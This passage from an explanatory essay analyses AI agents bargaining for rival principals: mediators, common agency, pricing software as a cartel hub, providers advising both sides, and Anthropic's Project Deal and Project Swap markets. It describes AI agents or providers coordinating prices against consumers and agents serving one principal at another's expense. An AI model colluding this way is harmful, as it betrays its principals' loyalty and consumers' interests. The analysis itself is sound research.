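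The August version replaces the regression with the average result for each pair of models under each set of rules. That solves this problem, but the averages are noisy. The 13 models can be assigned to the two principals in 169 ways, and there are 28 sets of rules, so each average covers about 17 games. If the results of single games had a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical average would be off by about 0.024, nearly as much as Ana's gain of 0.03.

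The games also differ in details such as how much players lose by delaying, and there are too few games for every pair of models to have played every variant. Some models may look better just because they played easier variants, which the regression was supposed to correct for. Redrawing the payoffs at random within their margins of error would show how often the effect still appears.

Another difficulty is that many of these games have several equilibria. Shapira and colleagues average the payoffs across all the equilibria that their algorithm finds. In the chair example, Ana gets $20, $50 or $26 depending on the equilibrium, so her average is $32, which she doesn't get in any of them. A new model could change such an average just by adding or removing one equilibrium.

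The regulator in this model also reacts to tiny differences in fairness scores. In the January version's table for the example, the winning rules scored 0.990 and the next best scored 0.988, so a small error could have led the regulator to different rules and different payoffs. The description of the winning rules also changed between versions. In January they banned messages and set no limit on rounds, while in August they allowed messages and stopped after 12 rounds, with the same payoffs in both versions. This was probably a labelling mistake, but a real regulator can't use the example to tell which rules are fairest.

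A real agency probably wouldn't rewrite its rules to raise fairness from 0.976 to 0.990. If it kept its current rules, Ana would use Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the example would no longer be a Poisoned Apple, but Ben would get only 0.40. Slower regulation would lead to fewer Poisoned Apples without necessarily protecting people like Ben. An online marketplace that adjusts its rules automatically would behave more like the regulator in the model.

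Shapira and colleagues describe their work as controlled evidence and don't claim that the effect has occurred in a real market. They also leave out of their analysis why anyone releases a model. Few principals could release one to gain an advantage in a negotiation, and a developer normally wants people to use its product. The example is good evidence that an unused model can matter, but I would put much less weight on the exact percentages.

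### Mediators for the choice of agent

The regulator changes the rules that the agents bargain under. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) suggests intervening earlier, when principals choose their agents. A mediator could ban some choices, pay for others, recommend combinations of agents, or control what the principals know when they choose. *Artificial Social Intelligence* (Tennenholtz and Madmon, 2026) argues more broadly that designers of AI agents tend to overlook the other agents that their own will deal with.

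In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two principals, again Ana and Ben here, each choose a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. Ben can also buy a tool that looks up market prices, which gives him more bargaining power. The payoffs after costs, with Ana's first, are:

| | Ana: strong | Ana: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben: strong** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Ben: cheap** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
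| **Ben: strong, with tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Ben: cheap, with tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Ana does best with the cheap model whatever Ben chooses, and Ben does best with the cheap model and the tool whatever Ana chooses. They each get 3.90 from these choices, although both would do better with strong models and no tool.

If a mediator bans the tool, both still choose cheap models, and their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table. But Ben loses 0.05, so he has a reason to oppose the ban or get around it.

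An optional mediator could avoid this problem. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes one for games in general. Each player submits a move and says whether the mediator may act for them. The mediator then finds the moves that give those who opted in the highest total payoff without making any of them worse off.

Suppose Ana submits the cheap model, Ben submits the cheap model with the tool, and both opt in. The mediator has to give each of them at least 3.90. The only other cell that does this has two strong models and no tool, so the mediator picks those models. Ana then gets 3.91 and Ben gets 4.23.

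This is an equilibrium. If Ben opts out, the mediator gives Ana her best reply, which is always the cheap model, and Ben gets at most 3.90. If Ana opts out, she also gets at most 3.90. Neither can gain by opting in with a different submission. The mediator therefore makes the better outcome stable without forcing anyone to take part.

However, it hasn't removed the old equilibrium. If Ben stays out, Ana gets 3.90 whether or not she opts in, and the same is true for Ben if Ana stays out. Ana also gains only 0.01 from the better equilibrium, which would be far too small to detect in a payoff table estimated from real negotiations.

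Payments can remove an unwanted equilibrium, sometimes for free. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two principals choose whether their agents will communicate in ordinary language or in a structured format. If both choose language, the first principal gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, each gets −2. Suppose a mediator promises a bonus of 8 to anyone who chooses language when the other doesn't. Each principal then does best by choosing language, whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never pays. Like the unused model, the promise affects the outcome without being used, but it works only if the principals believe that the mediator would pay.

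The mediator could instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Each would average 4, and neither would gain by ignoring the recommendation if the other followed it.

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, revised May 2026) tests mediation on the bargaining data from GLEE. Without a mediator, Ana would use Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Ben would use Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a mediator limits both to Google's Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash, their total payoff rises by about 11%. The mediator has to exclude Gemini 1.5 Flash because leaving it available allows another equilibrium that is worse than having no mediator.

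A more flexible mediator recommends a pair of models and gives the principals vouchers if both follow its advice. This raises the total payoff by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

These percentages may be misleading. The principals' payoffs without a mediator are 0.047 and 0.026, about a tenth or less of those in Shapira and colleagues' bargaining example, even though both papers use GLEE. The two papers seem to measure payoffs on different scales. Adding the same amount to every payoff wouldn't change the equilibria, but it could turn a 30% gain into a 2% one.

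All of these mediators except the coin toss need a reasonably accurate payoff table, and each new model makes the table out of date. The principals also need to trust the mediator. A platform that recommends models may also sell them, and it could earn more from a pair of expensive models than from the pair that suits its customers best.

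## One AI provider acting for rival principals

A mediator influences which agents the principals choose, but a provider can have more power because its own model may be acting for both sides. Economic theory offers three ways to analyse this, which differ in who makes the strategic choices. In common agency, rival principals each offer a contract to the same agent, who has preferences of its own. In outsourced pricing, a company designs software and offers it to competing firms, which decide whether to buy it. In the newest approach, the providers are the players, and clients follow their providers' instructions.

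### Rivals who hire the same agent

Bernheim and Whinston (1985), in *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, modelled firms that hand some of their marketing to agents. Each firm independently chooses its agent, its price and the agent's pay. In one equilibrium, every firm pays a common agent by commission and sets the cartel price, in effect "selling out" to a single party.

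The two price-setting firms from the chapter on managers illustrate the logic. Each firm sells 66 units minus twice its own margin plus its rival's margin. They earn 968 each when they compete and 1,089 each when they collude on a margin of 33. Suppose each firm sells its entire profit to the same agent for a fixed fee of 1,089 and lets the agent set its price. (This is a simplification, because Bernheim and Whinston's firms set their own prices.) The agent now keeps both profits, so it sets both margins at 33.

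Firm 1 wouldn't gain by bribing the agent to undercut firm 2. Its most profitable margin would be 24.75, which would raise its own profit by about 136 but lower firm 2's by about 272. Because firm 2's profit now belongs to the agent, firm 1 would have to compensate the agent for the whole loss. Firm 1 wouldn't gain by withdrawing either, because the agent would then refuse to pay 1,089 for firm 2's profit. If both firms went back to setting their own prices, each would earn 968.

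Unlike a manager's bonus, these contracts work even if neither firm sees the other's, because the common agent sees both and responds to both.

In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) extended the theory to any number of principals who can see the results of an agent's action but not the action itself. They proved that the principals' combined payments always induce the agent's action at the lowest possible cost. If cheaper combined payments could induce the same action, any one principal could adjust its own offer to bring the total down to that level and keep the saving.

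The action itself may still be the wrong one for the principals. They can reach the outcome they would have chosen together if the agent cares only about its average pay, has no preference between actions, or prefers the action that is best for them as a group. When none of these holds, they generally can't. A typical case is an agent that dislikes both risk and hard work. Suppose stronger incentives would cost 80 and lead to extra effort worth 60 to each of two principals. Together they would gain 40, but neither will pay 80 alone to gain 60, so the agent works too little.

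Bernheim and Whinston's remedies include a risk-neutral intermediary who collects the principals' offers and makes a single offer to the agent. This works only if the principals can't also deal with the agent directly.

The theory largely leaves open how the principals divide their gains. In the pricing example, fees of 1,000 and 1,178 would work as well as two fees of 1,089.

If the agent can accept only one contract, the principals have to bid against each other instead. *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent* (Briceño-Arias, Hernández-Santibáñez and Moreno-Garrido, 2026) shows that in equilibrium both offers must be worth the same to the agent. A salesperson may have time for only one employer, but an AI provider can run thousands of copies of a model, so its customers would get exclusivity only if they bargained for it.

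Current theory also covers agents with private information. According to an established result, each principal can then offer a menu of outcomes and let the agent pick. But Ana's best menu depends on Ben's, and vice versa. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) deals with this by treating Ben's menu as part of the agent's preferences. For each item Ana might offer, we work out how well off the agent would be after combining it with its favourite from Ben's menu. Ana then faces an ordinary problem with one principal and one agent.

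After solving this problem for each principal, we have to check that the solutions are compatible. An agent who is indifferent between two combinations may need to break the tie in favour of both principals, which isn't always possible. The method also misses equilibria that depend on what Feng calls "strategic shields", menu items that no agent ever picks but that stop a rival from changing its own menu. The unused AI model in Shapira and colleagues' example also matters even though nobody chooses it.

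In one of Feng's applications, two firms that sell to the same customer specialise in complementary bundles of products instead of competing across the whole range. But Feng's method works best when each principal cares only about its own deal with the agent. Competing firms usually care about each other's prices too, and Feng can extend the results to such cases only by assuming more about how the agent responds to unexpected offers.

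### Pricing software that competitors buy

A company that sells pricing software wants to maximise its own profit from the software, rather than its customers' profits. Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, asks how this affects prices. In his model, a single developer designs a program that adjusts prices to changes in demand, and offers it to two competing firms for a fixed fee. The program must behave the same way whether or not the other firm has bought it. Harrington imposes the fixed fee and this restriction because a developer that shared in both firms' profits, or whose programs recognised each other, could run a cartel.

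We can apply his model to the two firms above by letting demand vary. Suppose the 66 in the formula for sales becomes 36 or 96 with equal probability. A firm without software can't tell which it is, so it has to charge the same price in both cases. The table shows what happens when both firms make the same choice, before any fee:

| | Margin when demand is weak | Margin when demand is strong | Average profit per firm |
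|---|---|---|---|
| **No software** | 22 | 22 | 968 |
| **Each firm designs its own** | 12 | 32 | 1,168 |
| **Both buy the developer's** | 7 | 37 | 1,193 |

The average margin is 22 in every row. The developer doesn't raise it because firms would then pay less for the software. A firm whose rival has bought the software earns 1,193 if it buys too and 968 if it doesn't, so it will pay up to 225. If the developer raised the average margin to the collusive 33, two buyers would earn 1,314 each. But a firm that refused to buy could undercut its rival and earn about 1,225, so it would pay only 89 for the software.

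Making prices respond more strongly to demand doesn't have this drawback. It raises the profits of two firms that buy the software without helping a firm that refuses, because that firm can't tell when demand is strong. Compared with software that each firm designs for itself, the developer's version lowers consumer surplus by 175 and raises the firms' combined profit by only 50. Harrington finds that the effect is larger when the firms' products are more alike.

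These results assume that the developer and its customers have no agreement to keep prices high. If they do, the developer can act as the hub of a cartel. Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, explains that it would be good at this because it can tailor the cartel's prices to each customer group, spot cheating in the price data it receives from clients, and threaten to cut off a client who ignores its recommendations.

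In the United States, the legal dispute centres on RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In an amended complaint of January 7, 2025, the Department of Justice accused RealPage and some of the landlords and property managers who used its software of illegally agreeing to share information. Tenants who sued in 2022 went further and claimed that RealPage helped landlords agree not to compete on price. Harrington reports that the private lawsuits over apartments have survived motions to dismiss, while judges have dismissed some similar lawsuits over hotels. A lawsuit can survive such a motion if the conduct it alleges would be illegal, so these rulings don't establish that landlords colluded.

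An agreement is hard to prove. A manufacturer that discusses retail prices with competing shops looks suspicious, but a pricing company routinely discusses prices with competing clients. Some plaintiffs argue that no firm would give such a company confidential data unless its competitors were doing the same. Harrington replies that a firm could benefit from better pricing even if it were the only client. Whether it would benefit depends on the software. In the example above, if only one firm bought the developer's program, it would earn 968, the same as without it, because the program adjusts its price to demand more than is best for a firm whose rival's price stays fixed.

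*An economic test for an unlawful agreement to adopt a third-party's pricing algorithm* (Harrington, 2025) proposes looking at prices instead. If clients have an agreement, their prices should rise as more of their competitors adopt the software. If the developer is acting alone, the clients' average price shouldn't change.

A harder legal question is what to do if a developer harms buyers without its clients' knowledge. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington finds existing law inadequate for such problems. Sethi (2026) reads the law more broadly in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* and argues that an unlawful agreement requires neither private information nor shared intent.

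### Providers as the players

In *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026), a large population of clients plays many copies of a base game at once. The clients make no choices of their own, and each follows the instructions of one provider. They meet at random and don't know who advises the other side. Each provider aims to maximize the total payoff of its own clients.

Sharing a provider does not change the possible outcomes if each provider advises only one side. Suppose one provider advises every seller, another advises every buyer, and each seller deals with one buyer. One seller's actions don't affect the other sellers, so their provider can do no better than give each of them a best reply to the buyers' behavior. The same is true for the buyers' provider, so the only possible outcomes are the Nash equilibria of the base game. Two sellers who compete for the same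 customer count as different sides, because each one's price affects the other's sales.

The result can change when a provider has clients on both sides. In Shaki and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, each client gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −5 and the defector gets 0. A large provider advises 90% of the clients on each side, and a small one advises the other 10%.

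Nine times out of ten, the large provider's clients meet each other. If the small provider's clients defect, the large provider has three simple options:

- If all its clients cooperate, they average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3.
- If they all defect, they average −4.
- If it has one side cooperate and the other defect, they average −2.7.

It therefore tells them all to cooperate. The small provider's clients mostly meet these cooperators. They average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 by defecting and would get −2 by cooperating, so the small provider tells them to defect. This is the only equilibrium.

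Both groups do better than the −4 that everyone would get if clients decided for themselves. But the large provider's clients do worse than its competitor's, because the large provider bears most of the harm from defection and the small one bears little of it.

In a coordination game, having more clients can help a provider. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and those who choose the more popular number share a prize of 100. In the equilibrium Shaki and colleagues describe, each provider picks a number at random and gives it to all its clients. When the providers' numbers differ, the large provider's clients are usually in the majority. Across all games, they average about 34.7 per game, compared with 21.3 for the small provider's clients. In another of the paper's games, a medium-sized provider does best because the prize goes only to groups of exactly four.

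If the providers play repeatedly and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them a higher payoff than the others could limit it to, including cooperation by everyone in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The equilibrium is approximate, so a provider might gain slightly by deviating.

The providers can see that too many clients defected, but not who advised them, so they don't know whom to punish. In Shaki and colleagues' solution, the providers take turns being inspected. The provider under inspection occasionally makes test moves at secret, random times. The others know how many clients it has, and so how large a shift in behaviour it could cause alone. If another provider is cheating, its deviation will eventually coincide with a test, and the combined shift will be larger than the inspected provider could have caused alone. This clears the inspected provider,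 and the next one takes its turn. If the inspected provider is cheating, deviations show up too often, and the others punish it for a while.

As with program equilibria, the result doesn't settle which outcome the providers would choose. The protocol also seems too complicated for companies to arrive at by accident, though a simpler one might work in a market with only two or three providers.

### Would providers and clients behave like this?

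A client of the large provider who ignores its advice and defects gets −0.4 instead of −2.3. Shaki and colleagues defend the assumption that clients obey by citing evidence that people often follow bad advice from AI. In one study, participants accepted ChatGPT's incorrect answer in 9 of 13 cases. But those participants presumably thought the answer was right, whereas a client who can see the payoffs has a clear reason to disobey.

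Clients could also switch providers, which the model doesn't allow. If the large provider's share fell to 70%, its clients would average −2.9 and the small provider's −1.2. The instructions would stay the same, and clients would still gain by leaving. A provider that depends on subscriptions might therefore stop recommending cooperation before it lost many more customers.

The assumption that providers maximise their clients' total payoff is also doubtful. Shaki and colleagues say that today's systems typically aim to be useful to each user individually, and present their model as a forecast. They suggest that training on user feedback could push systems towards maximising the total, but the feedback would have to reflect the outcome for both sides, which users can't provide if they rate a reply before the deal closes.

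Online advertising fits the model better. Advertisers set budgets and goals, and a platform bids for them, sometimes for several advertisers who want the same slot. Since the platform places the bids, clients can't disobey an individual instruction. Suppose two of its clients value a slot at $10 and $8, and the highest outside bid is $3. If both bid their values in a second-price auction, the winner pays $8. If the platform holds back the lower bid, the winner pays $3, the other client loses nothing, and the seller loses $5.

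### Separate copies of the same model

Now suppose Ana and Ben negotiate through the same general-purpose AI model. Each has a separate copy, or instance, and neither instance can see the other's instructions.

Common agency fits this case poorly. Bernheim and Whinston's agent compares both principals' offers and makes one decision in response, whereas Ana's instance has no information about Ben's instructions and earns no commission. The theory would fit better if the provider took a percentage from both sides and used one system to set the terms.

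As in Harrington's model, an AI provider designs a single product before it knows who will use it against whom. But Harrington's developer sells software for one purpose, and its revenue depends on how that software performs against itself. Negotiations between two users are probably a small part of what people pay for in a general-purpose AI model, so its provider has less reason to design for those negotiations.

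In Shaki and colleagues' model, the instances can act together without sharing information, as long as they follow instructions that somebody wrote with both sides in mind. Unlike programs that cooperate with exact copies, they don't have to read each other's code.

If each instance tries to get the most for its own user, the provider isn't acting as a single player. In the dataset swap, both instances would then defect, just as two selfish models from different companies would. For current models, it therefore seems best to analyse Ana's and Ben's instances as two separate agents that share habits and weaknesses. That would change if the provider trained the model to maximise the average result of negotiations between its own copies, or told every instance to cooperate with other customers.

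### Loyalty to two sides

The law has long had rules for agents with conflicting duties. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of US agency law. An agent owes its principal a duty of loyalty, so it may not support the other side in a related transaction, help the principal's competitors, or use the principal's confidential information for somebody else. The agent must also tell the principal important facts it knows or should know. The same agent can act for several "coprincipals" in one transaction, but according to the *Restatement*, it may be unclear whom somebody is acting for, or whether they are anyone's agent at all.

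How these duties apply to Ana and Ben depends on who counts as the agent. Under the *Restatement*, only a person or an organisation can be an agent. An AI model is neither, so the instances cannot be separate agents, each loyal to its own user. If the provider is the agent, it is helping both sides of the same negotiation. If the provider only supplies a tool, it may not owe Ana or Ben these duties. Kolt argues for building a duty of loyalty into the design and regulation of AI agents.

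In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the large provider tells every client to cooperate, although each would do better by defecting. Strict loyalty would instead require a provider to give each client the best advice for that client alone. If both providers did this, everybody would defect and get −4. Clients might therefore agree in advance to a provider that puts their joint interest first. When the clients are competing sellers, however, their joint interest may be a higher price, and their customers have no say in the agreement.

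Kolt also discusses proposals that AI agents should disclose conflicts of interest and keep users' information confidential. These duties can clash when two users share a provider. If Ana's instance tells her that Ben uses the same model, it reveals information about Ben, and it may not even know that he does. The provider could warn all its customers that it also serves their competitors, and explain what it tells its model to do when two customers meet. That would protect Ben's privacy, but Ana still wouldn't know whether he was one of those customers.

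## Anthropic's agent marketplaces and what principals knew

Anthropic has twice run a market in which its model, Claude, traded on behalf of every participant, all of them Anthropic employees. In the first market, some employees unknowingly had a much weaker version of Claude than others, so the company could measure what a stronger agent was worth and whether principals could tell the difference.

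### Trading through Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 for 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write a custom prompt for each agent. Each volunteer started with $100 and afterwards received a gift card for that amount plus their agent's earnings, minus its spending.

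The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software picked agents at random, and each one picked could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language with no set procedure. Nobody could step in or approve a deal, though Anthropic says it doesn't think real agents should work this way.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, all based on the same interviews. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Employees could watch one market of each kind on Slack, but they didn't know how the markets differed or which one was real. The real market used only Opus and had more than 500 listed items. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met to hand over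 the goods.

The participants had few moves in the principal-level game. They could decide what to say in the interview, but they couldn't choose a model, see anyone else's instructions or revise their own after watching the agents trade. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to which agents people would choose, though it's better evidence of what a model is worth because Anthropic assigned the models at random.

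### A stronger model against tougher instructions

Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Anthropic also had Claude read the interviews and judge which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. The table shows both effects, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets calculated from the published p-values.

| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
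|---|---|---|
| **Deals per participant** | +2.07 (0.9 to 3.3) | Not reported |
| **Chance that a listed item sells, in percentage points** | +6.6 (−0.2 to 13.5) | +5.2 (−8 to 18) |
| **Price received as seller** | +$2.68 ($0.30 to $5.10) | +$0.95 (−$0.80 to $2.70) |
| **Price paid as buyer** | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.40 to $4.50) |

The price estimates for Opus compare sales of the same item in different markets. The median item sold for $12, so an advantage of about $2.50 is about a fifth of a typical price. Some gaps were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $35 when Haiku was. Opus opened at $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku opened at $40 and a buyer negotiated it down.

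Anthropic randomised the models but not who traded with whom. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the price estimates reflect that skill as well as haggling, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could make the estimates too high. The raw averages are even less reliable, because the $24.18 that Opus sellers got from Haiku buyers and the $18.63 they got from Opus buyers were for different items.

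The seller's gain from a better model is mostly the buyer's loss. If both sides move from Haiku to Opus, the two estimates nearly cancel and the price rises by only 23 cents. Suppose Opus costs each side an extra $1 per deal. Each side then gains by upgrading, whichever model the other uses. But if both upgrade, the seller is 77 cents worse off than if neither had, and the buyer $1.23 worse off. On price alone, they are in the same position as the owners who pay their managers to sell more.

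Upgrading could still benefit both sides if stronger models found trades that weaker ones missed. The deal counts show no obvious sign of this. The four markets averaged about 196 deals, and the real one, where everyone had Opus, had 186. Some of the extra deals that Opus users made may have come at the expense of Haiku users.

None of the effects of aggressive instructions is statistically significant, and Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more. I think the evidence for that comparison is weaker than it sounds. The intervals for aggressive instructions include the estimated benefits of Opus, so aggressive instructions could have helped about as much as a better model. Participants also chose their own instructions, and those who asked for aggression may have differed from the others in what they owned or how much they wanted to sell it.

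Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item. Anthropic attributes almost all of this to their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. The $0.95 in the table is what remains after accounting for those prices, though the description of this estimate is confusing because it gives a dollar figure for a regression on the share of a price range. But an asking price is also an instruction, so instructions did affect the result if some sellers named high prices as a bargaining tactic, rather than because they owned better things. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so the finding applies more clearly to a demand for tough bargaining than to the prices a principal sets.

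Those numbers may matter a good deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a simulation of AI agents buying and selling consumer products, buyers' agents with large budgets settled too readily, even though they were told to get the lowest possible price. A user might therefore save money by understating her budget, much as an advertiser can gain by misreporting her values to a bidding program. However, some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets, and some sellers' agents accepted less than the wholesale cost.

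Claude could follow instructions about style. One participant in Project Deal asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept this up across its listings and negotiations. In its first post looking for a bike, it also announced that it had up to $100 to spend, which a human buyer would usually keep quiet. The seller's agent asked for $75, and the two agents agreed on $65.

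### What the owners noticed

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and answered a survey, still without knowing which market was real. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it.

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants were about 0.2 points more satisfied with their Opus deals on another seven-point scale, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.378).

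The most direct test involved 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred what they bought and sold in their Opus market, and 11 preferred what they bought and sold in their Haiku market. If people had no preference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

Anthropic takes this to mean that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, and warns that people in real markets might not either. That is plausible, but 28 people are too few to show that there was nothing to notice. At least 20 of them would have had to choose the same model for the result to be significant. Even if two thirds of all such people preferred their Opus results, a survey of this size would probably miss it. The average fairness ratings could also hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

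Some of the 11 may have been right to prefer Haiku. The price comparison is between prices for the same item, while the survey asked about everything a person had bought and sold. Ana could reasonably prefer a market in which Haiku found her a bike to one in which Opus saved her $5 on a lamp.

An ordinary customer would have even less information, because she would see one result instead of four. If Haiku sold her bike for $38, she wouldn't know that Opus could have got $65. On the other hand, she might pay closer attention if she were selling a car. The participants had volunteered, worked for the company that makes Claude, and were spending $100 it had given them. They were also dealing with colleagues, and one participant told Claude it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The participants' satisfaction,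 and the 46% who said they would pay for such a service, are therefore weak evidence of how customers would react to agents bargaining with strangers or companies.

### Swapping books

Anthropic followed this with a more controlled market, described in *Project Swap* (September 24, 2026). Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books and negotiated swaps. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Clubic reports that 201 people took part.

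This time Anthropic could check how well the agents knew their principals. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with their agent's. The rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would get 50%. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right and 18 wrong.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Similarly, in the earlier Project Deal, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but didn't know he had the snowboard, and better bargaining wouldn't have fixed that.

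Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Clubic, half of the agents had instructions to be "ruthless", and the other half also had to make sure that everybody left with a book. Anthropic assigned these instructions, so the comparison avoids a problem in Project Deal, where different kinds of people may have chosen different instructions.

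The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones, so the instructions clearly changed their behaviour. But the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher, while agents on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than agents on Haiku, a difference six times as large. Clubic doesn't report the scale or margins of error for these figures.

A ruthless agent also has little to gain in a book swap. It can hold out for a different book, but it can't push for another $5, and if it holds out too long it may be left with the book it brought. Telling an agent to be ruthless might help much more in a salary negotiation.

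Another weakness of the scores is that, according to Clubic, they come from Claude's ranking of the books rather than the participant's own. That ranking is right about 61% of pairs, so an agent that trades up on it will sometimes get its principal a book they like less. The errors may be rarer for books far apart in the ranking, but part of the stronger model's advantage probably consists of trades for books that Claude ranked higher but participants didn't prefer.

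### When the writer makes the difference

Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra reach a quite different result about instructions in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). They had people write instructions for agents that would buy and sell on their behalf, then compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. Outcomes were, if anything, more spread out with agents than when people negotiated for themselves, even though having everyone use the same technology might be expected to make outcomes more alike.

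To find out where the spread came from, the researchers matched agents with many counterparties. If Ana's agent gets a better price than Ben's from one seller, she may have been lucky, but if it does better against the same twenty sellers, the difference must come mostly from what Ana and Ben wrote. The researchers found that the writer's identity mattered as much as the information or code that agents shared, and often more.

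The writers' gender and personality also helped to predict how well their agents did, although the agents had no access to this information. Some of the patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, so a person's own record as a negotiator could be a poor guide to how well her agent will do.

Imas, Lee and Misra use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue one's own goals. They found that it varied significantly between people and that individual characteristics predicted it. They also warn of "specification hazard", where an AI agent may work hard at the goal it was given when the principal has left out or misstated something she cares about. The name recalls moral hazard, the standard economic problem in which an agent instead slacks off when the principal can't watch.

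Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is "somewhat in tension" with this research. Much of the tension disappears when we compare what each experiment varied. Project Deal tested one feature of the instructions, whether they asked for aggressive bargaining. Suppose half of the participants gave instructions that earned them $5 more per item than average, the other half gave instructions that earned them $5 less, and both halves were equally likely to ask for aggressive bargaining. The test would find no effect of aggression, even though the choice of instructions made a difference of $10 per item.

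Anthropic's method for measuring the value of Opus is also designed to remove such differences. Anthropic compares the number of deals each participant made in the two mixed markets, so anything that stays the same about the participant, including their instructions, cancels out. This is the right way to isolate the effect of the model, but it doesn't estimate how much the instructions mattered overall.

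The interviews probably narrowed the differences too. In *Agentic Interactions*, people had to write their own instructions, so someone who wrote poor ones could end up with an agent that performed poorly. In Project Deal, Claude asked everyone about prices, wishes and style, and Anthropic put the answers into a prompt. Participants who wouldn't have thought to state a minimum price may have given one because Claude asked. If so, a good interview can make up for some lack of machine fluency, and a provider could offer one to every customer. It can't make up for all of it, since one participant still ended up with two identical snowboards.

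Imas, Lee and Misra compare the writer's influence with that of what the agents had in common, whereas Anthropic compared its strongest model with its smallest, so they don't claim that the writer matters more than the strength of the model. Both results could hold in the same market. A buyer with Haiku might gain most by switching to Opus, and once everybody has Opus, the remaining differences would come from what people tell it. The results of the prompt-writing competition are consistent with this, since they varied widely even though all the entrants used the same small model.

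Who gains from AI agents will depend partly on which effect is larger. Stronger models often cost more, and Clubic reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who led the research on that competition, told the Financial Times that reserving the best ones for wealthier people could widen inequalities in bargaining power. If fluency matters more, the advantage will go to people who are good at telling a machine what they want, whether or not they are rich or good at haggling.

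### Norms for agents that negotiate

Anthropic is now working on how its agents should treat the other side. According to Clubic and The Insider, the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that the company had consulted law firms about how lawyers pursue a client's interests while staying fair to the opposing party. The newspaper's two sources said Anthropic was considering how hard an agent should push, when it should ask its user for approval, and how far it should trust other agents. Anthropic declined to comment.

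Users could sign a document for their agents to show, setting out the agents' authority and its limits. This could reassure a seller that a deal will stand, and it could also change the bargaining. If Ben's agent can show that it has no authority to pay more than $60, the document works like the bet Schelling's house buyer made, as long as Ben can't quickly sign another. But a document that authorises $100 would reveal as much as the cowboy's first post did. Ben would want to prove that his agent can make a binding deal while keeping its price limit private.

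Requiring the agent to check with its user before closing a deal would have saved the snowboard's buyer some money. It would also weaken any claim that the agent can't go higher, because the other side could ask the agent to check with its user.

Fairness is harder for one company to settle alone. If Claude avoids exploiting weaker opponents and a competitor's model doesn't, customers who want the best possible price have a reason to switch, just as Ben had a reason to buy the selfish model when Ana used the generous one. Evidence from Project Deal suggests that many customers might not notice the difference in price, which could make a fairness norm easier to sustain but could equally let a provider sell them a weak negotiator.

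## Safe Pareto improvements: helping both principals without predicting the agents

The employees in Anthropic's markets let their agents bargain without knowing what deals would result. When a clash between agents would be harmful, principals may want protection against it. They could submit programs that read each other's code, but program equilibria allow so many outcomes that the principals would first have to agree on one. Agreement is hard to reach if each principal expects her own agent to win.

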